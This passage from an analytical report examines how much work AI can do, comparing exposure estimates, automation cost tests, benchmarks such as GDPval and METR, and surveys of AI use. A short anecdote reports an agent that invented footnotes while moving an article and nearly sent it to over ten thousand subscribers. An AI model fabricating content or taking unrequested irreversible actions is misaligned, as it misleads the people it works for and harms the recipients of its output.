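The effect on L3 is less certain because full delegation is concentrated in clerical work and rare among managers and professionals. Weighting by wage bill counts managers more and clerks less, so it could lower the fully delegable share of a rich country's work while raising the partly delegable share.

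The weighting of tasks within occupations affects the estimate less than the choice of AI rater does. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weighted all tasks equally, instead of by importance and frequency, the world figure for L2 and above rose only to 38.6%.

### Why other estimates are higher or lower

In June 2026, the French Treasury charted 13 published estimates, which range from 5% to 60%. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026) presents them all as percentages of total employment, but several measure something else.

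Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of the chart, at 5%. This is probably his 4.6%, the part of the exposed fifth that he expects firms to find worth automating within ten years. Much of the difference between his estimate and the others arises because many of them do not exclude work that would cost too much to automate. The chart could therefore mislead readers into thinking he considers far less work exposed than most researchers do.

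The chart also includes the 19% from *GPTs are GPTs*, which is the share of workers whose jobs have at least half their tasks exposed. Acemoglu's 20% is a share of the economy's work by value. The two figures are close by coincidence, and they come from different labels in the same research project, so the 19% is not independent support for the 20%.

Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, but the chart shows this as 25% of jobs. A quarter of tasks could mean a quarter of every job or all of one job in four, with very different consequences for workers. The Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu estimates differ by only five percentage points, which is less than the effect of correcting the weight on T3, so the gap is too small to show that they disagree about what AI can do.

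The highest figure in the chart is the International Monetary Fund's estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced countries are exposed. It combines 33% of jobs at risk, where AI could do a significant share of the tasks, with 27% where AI would mainly help the worker. A 2023 International Labour Organization estimate uses the same two categories, with 5% of jobs in advanced countries at risk and 13% where AI would help. The two organisations disagree much more about jobs at risk than about jobs where AI would help, but the combined totals don't show this.

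The Iceberg Index, from a 2025 study led by MIT, uses the same kind of weighting as Acemoglu's estimate but gives a lower figure. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) reports that current AI tools overlap with skills worth 11.7% of the US wage bill, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year. The index measures skills instead of tasks. The closest comparison is the 15.1% of wages that Bouquet and Sheffi find in tasks where an LLM alone would halve the time, since both figures exclude software that hasn't been built yet.

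An AI tool that shares a skill with a worker, such as reading invoices, may still be unable to finish any of the tasks that use it. An overlap in skills is therefore not enough to show that AI "can already perform work" worth 11.7% of wages, as the article's headline claims.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga arrive at 40.2% of US labour time, almost the same number as Arnon, by a different route. They count a task if it meets three conditions:

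- It requires no more than judgement in context, which excludes expert synthesis and original discovery.
- A worker can do it entirely on a computer.
- No professional or legal rule restricts the use of AI for it.

Another 19.6% of labour time meets the first two conditions but fails the third, mostly because of professional standards (11.5%) or statutory regulation (8.0%). Without the third condition, the total would be about 60%. Arnon has no such condition but requires that AI could do at least half of the task, so both studies reach 40% but exclude different work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that by March 2026 the best models could do research-level mathematics of a kind they class as expert synthesis. Their limit on difficulty was therefore already cautious, and the share is probably higher at the end of 2026.

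Some studies include robots. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* estimates that existing technologies, including agents and robots, could in theory automate 58% of work hours in ten European countries and a similar share in the United States. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform tasks making up 34% of US working hours, and that about 80% of working time is exposed to either robots or LLMs. Subtracting the robot share from the total implies that at least about 46% of working time is exposed to LLMs, and more if some tasks are exposed to both.

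The 80% figure depends on a generous threshold as well as a wider range of technology. Anthropic counts a physical task as exposed if a robot can do it at all, and most of these robots work only in limited settings. A robot that moves boxes in a purpose-built warehouse may be useless in a crowded stockroom, but the task description is the same in both places.

An estimate of exposed work can approach 100% if the threshold is low enough. The company Seampoint's own analysis puts work that AI could in theory "delegate or assist" at 92% of US wages. It considers only 15.7% of that work, or about 14% of wages, ready to delegate under realistic constraints. This is weak evidence from a company website, but the gap illustrates that calling a task exposed means little if any amount of help is enough.

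The table shows the choices behind the main estimates. The figures are for the United States, except McKinsey's.

| Estimate | Share | Technology | What counts as exposed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg Index, reported by Space Daily | 11.7% | AI tools of 2025 | Skills that overlap with the tools | Wages |
| Acemoglu | 20% | LLMs, rated in 2023 | AI could do at least 90% of the task | Wages |
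| Arnon | 40% | LLMs, rated in 2023 | AI could do at least 50% of the task | Wages |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | 40.2% | AI of early 2026 | Digital tasks of limited difficulty that no rule restricts | Working time |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | 51.9% | Agents of October 2026 | An agent could do substantial parts of the task | Employment |
| McKinsey | 58% | Agents and robots | Automation is possible in theory | Working time |
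| Anthropic | About 80% | LLMs and robots | Either technology could do or speed up the task | Working time |

None of the differences between these rows comes from weighting alone, but the worked example and Bouquet and Sheffi's results suggest that weighting usually changes the estimate by a few percentage points. The threshold for exposure and the technology considered can double the estimate or more. When two estimates disagree, it therefore makes sense to compare what the researchers counted as exposed before comparing how they added it up.

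### A fifth of work is not a fifth of jobs or GDP

Exposed work is scattered across many jobs. In the example with two occupations, 23% of work by value is exposed, but the worker in occupation A still spends 35% of the time on tasks that aren't exposed, and the four in occupation B spend 95%. Arnon finds that AI could do all the work in only about 1% of US jobs. Employers could still cut jobs by dividing the remaining tasks among fewer people, but how many they would cut depends on demand for the product, the cost of reorganising and whether the tasks can be separated, none of which an exposure estimate measures.

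When AI takes over a task, the economy gains only the saving in cost, because it already had the task's output. Acemoglu's estimate that AI could automate about a fifth of work by value is therefore not a forecast of GDP growth. If firms used AI for all of that fifth of the economy's work and cut its cost by a quarter, the total saving would be about 5%. Acemoglu expects a much smaller gain over ten years, no more than 0.66% in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), because he thinks firms will find it worthwhile to automate only a small part of the exposed work.

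## Which exposed tasks are worth automating

The cost test Acemoglu applies excludes more than three quarters of the work he counts as exposed. A task passes only if building, running and checking an AI system costs less than the labour it saves.

Suppose a bank reconciliation takes a bookkeeping clerk four hours. A clerk on the median wage costs an employer about $35 an hour, including benefits, so the reconciliation costs $140. If an agent can do it for $5 of computing and a clerk needs one hour to check the result, the firm saves $100. If checking takes three hours, the firm saves only $30, and it still has to recover the cost of connecting the agent to its bank and accounting systems. Halving the price of computing would add $2.50 to either saving.

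Once agents are cheap and do a lot of work, checking that work can become the main cost of automation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few firms use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so most have probably not reached this point.

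### The cost of automating visual work

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied the cost test to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched O\*NET for work that consists of looking at something, such as examining trays for missing items, and found 420 tasks. For each task and firm, they compared the cost of a system that performs as well as a competent worker with the cost of the labour it would replace. In simplified form, a firm automates if:

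B + Σ (M + R) ÷ 1.05ᵗ < Σ (w × v × n) ÷ 1.05ᵗ

B is the cost of building the system, including data and training. M is the yearly cost of maintenance and retraining, and R is the yearly cost of running the system. On the other side, w is what a worker costs per year, v is the task's share of the job, and n is the number of workers who do the task. Both sums cover five years, and dividing by 1.05ᵗ gives less weight to later years.

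Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their job, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year in wages. The researchers' general estimate is that a vision system costs $1.765 million to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $3 million over five years, before any spending on data or computing. Even counting the bakers' benefits, a firm would need roughly 150 bakers to break even.

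Higher accuracy also makes a system more expensive, because it requires more data. Svanberg and colleagues asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated how much data a system would need to match that accuracy. Their formula implies that halving the error rate takes more than 300 times as much data.

"Beyond AI Exposure" reports that vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay in US non-farm businesses, and that the vision tasks worth automating account for 0.4%. The 23% figure comes from these estimates. It is a share of the pay for vision tasks, not of jobs or of everything AI could do, and it assumes that each firm builds its own system at roughly 2023 prices.

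Most firms are too small to profitably automate much of their visual work with their own systems. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, a size that more than 99.9% of US firms don't reach, could profitably automate less than a tenth of it. That proportion would be much higher if firms could share a system or adapt a ready-made one.

| Assumption | Share of pay for vision tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
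| Each firm builds its own system (main estimate) | 23% |
| The system delivers twice the value of the worker | 30% |
| The most favourable change to any single cost | 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team sets the system up | 49% |
| One system serves the whole US economy | 88% |

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that firms will reach the 88% soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, many firms will not share their data, and a supplier would have to win over thousands of separate customers.

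The cost figures are less reliable than the formula makes them look. The researchers take the engineering costs from a case study of one project, which predicted time series and didn't involve images, and apply them to every task. About 40% of the tasks also need more than 95% accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the cost curve.

### From a fifth of work to 0.66%

Acemoglu uses the 23% to turn an exposed share into a forecast of productivity. His column *Don’t Believe the AI Hype* gives the remaining figures:

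1. About 20% of the economy's work by value is exposed, and 23% of that is worth automating, which leaves 4.6%.
2. In studies of customer service and simple writing tasks, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4%.
3. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years.

That productivity gain is less than 0.07% a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Acemoglu expects GDP to rise more, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, because AI will also lead firms to invest more. His April 2024 draft put the ten-year productivity gain at 0.71%, and a slightly higher figure for labour's share of costs would account for the difference.

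Multiplying the figures relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving on a task raises total output in proportion to the task's share of it. In a competitive economy, the price of an hour of work reflects what that hour could produce elsewhere, so if firms save resources worth 0.66% of output, they can use them to produce about that much more. Firms may also reorganise production around the cheaper task, but they were already using the cheapest arrangement they knew, so they gain little extra from reorganising after a small change in costs.

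The theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose AI made a fifth of all work 90% cheaper. Multiplying the two figures gives a saving of 18%, which is correct if the economy keeps using the same mix of tasks. But if firms and customers used so much more of the cheaper work that its share of spending stayed the same, the saving would be about 37%. With Acemoglu's inputs, the two cases differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so his multiplication is sound for the gains he assumes, though it would be unreliable for much larger ones.

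### Does the 23% apply to language models?

A language model's developer pays to build it and spreads that cost over millions of users. A firm that uses the model is therefore most like a firm using one of the shared vision systems in the table, not a bakery building its own system.

Svanberg and colleagues expect their economic reasoning to hold for language models, but they acknowledge two differences. Skill with language carries over between settings more readily than skill with images, and firms already have large stores of text. They still expect many firms to need fine-tuning, which is further training on a firm's own material to teach the model about its products, for example. Members of the same team argue in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that whether such customisation pays depends on how well the system must perform and how many customers its supplier can reach. AI agents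 in 2026 can often look up a product in the firm's files, so fine-tuning is probably a smaller obstacle for office work than the researchers expected.

Another problem is that the 23% reflects costs in about 2023, while Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years. In simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, vision tasks accounting for half of the pay for such tasks would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs fell by 50% a year. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

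The price of a given level of language-model performance has fallen quickly, which supports the faster scenario. But computing is only one cost, and Svanberg and colleagues point out that the costs that fall most slowly determine the pace. For an agent, those are likely to be connecting it to a firm's systems and paying people to check its work. For language tasks at the end of 2026, 23% is therefore probably too low and 88% too high. Around 50% is a reasonable guess, because vision systems reach 49% when a small team only has to set up a ready-made model, but nobody has measured the figure for language models.

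### How much the inputs change the result

The table repeats Acemoglu's calculation with different inputs but keeps the cost saving at 14.4%. One of the inputs is the 40% exposed share that Arnon obtained from the same ratings by counting tasks AI could do at least half of.

| Share of exposed work worth automating | Productivity gain if 20% of work is exposed | Productivity gain if 40% is exposed |
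|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 88% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Using 40% and 50% raises the gain to more than four times Acemoglu's estimate, but it is still below 0.3% a year. Forecasts of much larger gains also depend on a larger cost saving.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to project that better models will raise productivity on exposed tasks by 175.1%. Multiplying this by an exposed share of 19.9% and a labour share of 57% gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, roughly thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. Leaving out the cost test makes the result more than four times larger, and the larger effect on each task explains most of the remaining difference.

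The 20% is too high even if the projection is right, because a rise in productivity does not produce an equal percentage saving in cost. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs about 36% of the original time for the same work, so the labour saving is 64%. Using 64% in the same multiplication gives about 7%, or 1.7% with the 23% cost test.

Acemoglu's own saving of 27% does not fit the rest of his calculation well either, because it comes from studies in which people worked with AI's help, whereas Svanberg and colleagues tested whether replacing the worker on a task saves money. If AI did all the labour in the 4.6% of work that passes this test, the gain could approach 2.5%, less the cost of the systems.

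Acemoglu argues that even his 0.66% forecast may be too high, because the early studies covered easy-to-learn tasks. Later gains will have to come from harder tasks, he says, where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) gives the same two reasons for his modest forecast: few tasks are profitable to automate, and the evidence on savings comes mostly from easy ones. Agents have improved a great deal since those studies, so the 27% savings estimate may already be too low for easy tasks. His point about hard tasks still has support. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that agents' success rates fall sharply as tasks become more complex.

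### Gains outside the calculation

The calculation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. New tasks could also add to output, and they have mattered a great deal in the past. Acemoglu leaves them out of the 0.66% because nobody can say what they will be. In the MIT article, he asks where new tasks for people will come from and answers, "I don’t think we know those yet". He also warns that some may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Both points are fair, but leaving new tasks out amounts to assuming that their contribution is zero. Uncertainty about them is a reason to give a wide range of forecasts instead.

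Economists can include them by making an explicit assumption. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* divides tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates, and lets readers enter their own expectations for AI's capabilities and use. The results for 2030 range from business as usual, through growth at about twice the normal rate, to growth faster than any in economic history. These results depend heavily on the assumptions, so they do not by themselves refute Acemoglu's low figure.

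Faster research could have the largest effect, because discoveries can raise productivity even in work that doesn't use AI. Acemoglu considered major advances unlikely within ten years. That judgement looks weaker now that the best models can do research-level mathematics, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga reported in March 2026. But discoveries take time to reach production, and some stages of research are hard to speed up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2025 argument by Jones that these stages become bottlenecks. If AI designs a drug in a day, the clinical trial may still take years.

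AI can also improve work that machines already do, such as detecting card fraud. Acemoglu sets this aside because he argues that generative AI affects different tasks from earlier digital technology. That is a weak reason, since the methods behind language models also improve fraud detection and robots. A calculation based on labour savings also leaves out improvements in quality, such as when a system finds a tumour the radiologist would have missed.

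### When partial automation costs less

A yes-or-no cost test can miss savings from automating part of a task. Suppose a task costs $100 in labour, and a firm can choose among three versions of an AI system:

| Version | Cost of the system | Labour saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $20 | $60 | $40 |
| Very good | $60 | $85 | $25 |
| Near-perfect | $200 | $100 | −$100 |

The firm can save $40 by buying the good system and leaving the rest of the work to a person. Under a test that covers only full replacement, the task would not be worth automating, since the near-perfect system costs twice as much as the worker.

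Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the 2024 vision study, modelled this choice in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, each improvement in accuracy costs more than the one before. The labour saved depends on how much uncertainty the system leaves for a person to resolve, so automating a task with many possible answers saves less labour at a given accuracy. They estimated the costs from fine-tuning experiments and asked 3,778 people who know the work how accurate the work has to be.

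By a newer estimate, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for individual firms, and most of the labour saving comes from partial automation. The earlier estimate of 23% is not directly comparable. It counts all the pay for a task that passes the test, while under partial automation people keep some of the work, and the cost model has also changed. The lower figure therefore does not mean that AI has become less economical.

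Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But they also find that when all firms that do a task share one system, the firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. Since many firms already share the same language models, office work may move closer to full automation than the 11% suggests. How far it goes will also depend on whether people can find the cases that need their attention without checking everything.

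### Robots that can do the work but cost too much

Almost no physical tasks pass the cost test. Robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks, which make up 34% of US working hours, but Anthropic found that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

Choi Hyo-kyung's (2026) Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능* ("Robots can do 74% of physical work"), says the researchers distinguished robots that work only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from those that can cope with fairly orderly sites, such as warehouses, or unpredictable ones, such as roads. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair jobs are not, because robots can do little of that work even under controlled conditions.

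The cost of a robot depends on the whole job that a task is part of. Packing is one of the few areas where robots can compete, since they can do 97% of the work. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. According to Choi, automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year. If that continues, Anthropic estimates that the cost-competitive share of working hours will take 40 years to reach 10%, by which time prices would have fallen by about 70%. The forecast depends heavily on this trend, since prices falling by 10% a year would reach the same level in about 12 years. Making robots 20% cheaper would raise the share to only 0.8%.

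Less than 1% of the work that robots can do passes the cost test, compared with 23% for vision systems. The gap is so large that there is little reason to expect the vision figure to hold for other technologies.

### Building cost and local conditions into the label

Researchers can make cost part of the exposure label instead of applying a cost test after labelling the tasks. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to label 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 economies. A task counts as exposed if available technology could credibly take over a significant share of its labour in that country, given the country's costs, infrastructure and ways of organising work.

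The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures count every task equally and include ordinary software and robots as well as AI, so they can't be compared directly with the fifth of US work by value. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. In low-income countries, software that follows fixed rules accounts for more than half of exposed tasks.

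The labels depend heavily on local conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks are exposed under the US label but not under the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The model's explanations suggest this is partly because automation is easier where firms have machinery, digital records and connected systems, and harder where work relies on local knowledge and personal trust. For example, an agent that could do a bank reconciliation in Chicago may not be able to do one for a shop that keeps its accounts on paper.

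A language model could produce differences like these by assuming that poor countries use less technology. Garg and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels predict what firms do in countries excluded when fitting the predictions. In 11 of 12 countries, local labels predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did. In European data, adding the local AI labels improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries. The labels are much less informative about single tasks. Their association with the use of Claude was about 0.02 for single tasks, compared with about 0.2 for broad kinds of work activity.

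Since the labels already allow for cost, multiplying China's 61.6% by 23% would account for cost twice. Combining cost and capability in one label also makes the labels harder to update. When prices fall, Svanberg and colleagues can change one number in their formula, but Garg and colleagues would have to relabel every task in every country.

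## Exposure compared with what AI can do and what workers use it for

Exposure labels are predictions, and researchers can test them by giving AI the tasks and asking people to judge the results. A less direct test is to check whether workers use AI for those tasks.

### Testing AI on samples of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks and matched each one to O\*NET. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

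For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared AI models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the professionals by February 2026.

Parity with professionals on this score does not give the share of tasks AI can do, because a product that loses the comparison may still be good enough to use, and two poor products can tie. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess from its style which product came from an AI.

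Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked whether AI's work was good enough to use. Their MIT team wrote realistic examples of more than 3,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text and had over 40 language models attempt them. People with experience in the relevant job gave more than 17,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge the work. A rating of 7 or more means the work is at least minimally sufficient without edits.

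About 60% of the responses passed. For tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, counting only tasks that involve text.

The pass rate depends heavily on the quality standard. For tasks that take four hours, like the bank reconciliation, the curves fitted to all models together imply that about 59% of responses would be minimally sufficient, 48% at least average and 25% superior.

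An exposure label can be right even when a response fails this test. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the work is useful after editing, and a draft that needs editing could still halve the time a clerk spends on a task. The tests also leave out most tasks that raters think language models can't do. Mertens and colleagues, for example, kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated a time saving of at least 10%. Their results can therefore show that some labels overstate exposure, but they provide little evidence about tasks wrongly labelled as unexposed.

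### Whole projects and time horizons

The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance project as a success if evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had scored nearly 50% on GDPval. The two tests use different tasks and graders, but much of the gap probably exists because a single serious fault can make a whole project unusable.

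Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives the 41.3% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An exposure label that far overstated AI's ability to complete whole projects in 2025 may therefore have been roughly right a year later.

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software, and METR can check many of the answers objectively. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Few firms would leave a model with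 a 27-hour horizon unchecked, because it still fails half the tasks of that length.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 3.8 months for office work in general, but task length mattered much less. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate only from 60% to about 52%. When length matters so little, the time horizon overstates progress, because it becomes ten times longer when the success rate rises from 50% to 58%, a change that a clerk using the software would hardly notice.

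If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-related tasks by 2029, where success means minimally sufficient work. Near-perfect work would take several years longer.

### Why passing a test is different from doing the job

GDPval gives the model all the information it needs for each task. It leaves out tasks that depend on personal data, a company's own software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. A bank reconciliation task in GDPval's format would come with the statement, the ledger and clear instructions. In a real office, the clerk might have to find out which of two ledgers is current and call a supplier about a missing invoice. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

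Epoch AI tested this difference in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its own research and operations. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for firms that want to use AI to check AI's work.

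Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards, so the result may not apply to routine office work. Even in this test, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But work that scores 82% may still be unusable until somebody finds and fixes the other 18%.

Agents can also fail at tasks that seem trivial. In the February test, an Epoch employee asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, part of a publishing routine that takes a person about two hours. One agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Agents have improved since, but it is still hard to predict from a task statement which step will cause trouble.

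Tests can also understate what AI can contribute because they usually allow no questions or corrections, whereas a worker using AI can ask for a second draft. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with instructions that included checking its work thoroughly. They also estimated that professionals could save time and money by trying the model first and doing the task themselves if it failed. A model that cannot replace a person on a task may therefore still pass the 2023 test of halving the time that person needs.

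### From conversations to "observed exposure"

Anthropic uses conversations with Claude as evidence of how people use AI. Handa and colleagues describe how a model reads each conversation and picks the O\*NET task that fits best, narrowing from broad groups of tasks to a single task statement. The model also classifies the use as automation or augmentation.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) matches the 2025 data to 17,925 occupation-task pairs and finds recorded AI use for only 2,347 of them, or 13%. It counts 1,626 of these as augmentation and 721 as automation. The paper treats the remaining pairs as manual, which simplifies economic modeling, but people may still use AI for some of them.

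Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), also at Anthropic, calculate an occupation's "observed exposure" by combining such records with ratings of what language models can do. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records show enough work-related use for it. Automated use gets full credit and augmentation gets half. They average these scores across the occupation's tasks, weighted by the time spent on each. Suppose clerks spend 30% of the week on tasks that people hand over to Claude, 20% on tasks that people do with its help, and the rest on tasks with no recorded use. The occupation's observed exposure is 30% + (20% / 2) = 40%.

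Actual scores are usually much lower. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) reports an average of 8% across 756 occupations, a median of zero and a maximum of 75%. The average ζ score, which counts tasks that a language model could speed up with or without extra software, is 51%. Part of this gap comes from using one company's records and giving augmentation half credit, so the gap doesn't measure only how far use lags behind capability. Observed exposure also misses tasks that the original raters wrongly labelled as unexposed, because it counts only tasks already rated as feasible.

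### What chat logs miss

A conversation usually does not reveal the user's occupation, so the same request can fit several O\*NET tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data. In O\*NET, this belongs to the professor's task of researching topics in their field. A classifier that sees only the conversation may choose "analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET does not list for economics professors.

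The same problem inflates the share of use assigned to a few general-purpose categories. More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data count as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report. Bick and colleagues compared 332 groups of tasks and found that the top ten made up 46% to 61% of use in data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, compared with 22% in their own survey of workers. Correlations between the companies' data are also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

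Even perfect sorting would not reveal how many workers use AI for a task. The number of chats about a task depends on three things:

Chats = people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

A log of AI messages doesn't measure how many workers use AI for a task. Suppose 1,000 clerks reconcile accounts and 1,000 write letters. If 10% of the first group use AI for reconciliations and send 20 messages each, the log contains 2,000 messages about reconciliations. If 80% of the second group use AI for letters and send one message each, it contains 800 messages about letters. Reconciliation would look two and a half times as important, although only an eighth as many clerks use AI for it. The log also omits people who don't use AI, and the 2025 data from Anthropic and OpenAI left out employer accounts.

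### Asking workers what they use AI for

In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in August 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers what they use generative AI for. Their online survey covers Americans aged 18 to 64, with about 5,000 respondents in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers name their occupation, see its ten most important activities in O\*NET, and mark which are part of their job and which generative AI regularly helps them with. These activities are somewhat broader than O\*NET's task statements.

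We can use the survey answers to calculate an adoption rate, the share of people doing a task who use AI for it. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each exposure score explains. This comparison uses the 332 broader groups of tasks.

| Exposure score | Variation across occupations | Variation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α (a language model alone) | 5% | 7% |
| β (half credit for extra software) | 40% | 34% |
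| ζ (full credit for extra software) | 50% | 44% |
| Webb's patent score | 23% | |
| Felten and colleagues' ability score | 53% | |

The α score does worst, probably because few workers still use the kind of bare chatbot it describes. The success of ζ suggests that the raters in 2023 were fairly good at guessing which software tools developers would build. It shows that ζ ranks occupations fairly well, but not that ζ correctly estimates the amount of exposed work.

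Exposure scores are much worse at predicting an individual worker's use of AI. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether they use AI at work, and the occupation's ζ score explains only 8%. For individual tasks, knowing which task it is explains 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, so some people use AI for much of their work while others with the same tasks hardly use it.

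Bick and colleagues call AI adoption widespread but shallow. The share of workers who use AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations and for about 40% of tasks. But it exceeds 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and the highest share is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

Two other studies also found that AI was used for a limited range of tasks. LeadDev's *What 15 million Gemini conversations tell us about AI at work* (2026) describes a Google study which found that AI was used for 21% of the tasks in the typical occupation that had adopted it. According to TechInformed, US Census Bureau researchers found that nearly 65% of firms using generative AI for work tasks limited it to one to three types of task.

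The share of working hours spent using AI is smaller still. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same series of surveys, shows that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. They spent 5.3% of all working hours using it, and it saved 2.1% of working hours. People may not notice AI that is built into other software, so actual use is probably somewhat higher.

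### Traces of work delegated to agents

Setting up an agent to do a task repeatedly takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, so Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of delegation in "skill files", which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. They started with 3.8 million files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept about 888,000 after removing duplicates and files that were unusable or unrelated to work. A language model turned each file's description and each O\*NET task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An occupation scores high on their index if its tasks are close in meaning to the average skill file.

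Computer programmers score highest, and oral surgeons lowest. The index correlates at 0.56 with a score for how well AI could learn an occupation's tasks by reinforcement learning, at 0.47 with ζ and at only 0.26 with observed exposure. Lee and colleagues conclude that people build agents where the technology can do the work reliably. That may be true, but a task also scores higher if its wording is similar to that of the files. A task with one excellent agent and no other related files would score low, and a task described in software terms could score high even if no agent can do it.

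Other researchers count the tools that agents can use, such as a program that reads a calendar or sends a payment. Developers publish many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI to other software. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Over that period, the share of downloads going to tools that let agents change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%.

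Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026) covers 696,291 tools from seven public directories. A language model compared each tool with the closest O\*NET task and judged that only 2.6% could carry out the whole task. These tools match 1,380 task statements, roughly 7% of O\*NET's total, and 419 of 923 occupations have no matching tasks. Many of the other tools do something smaller than an O\*NET task. An agent might combine several of them to reconcile a bank account, though none would count as doing the reconciliation on its own.

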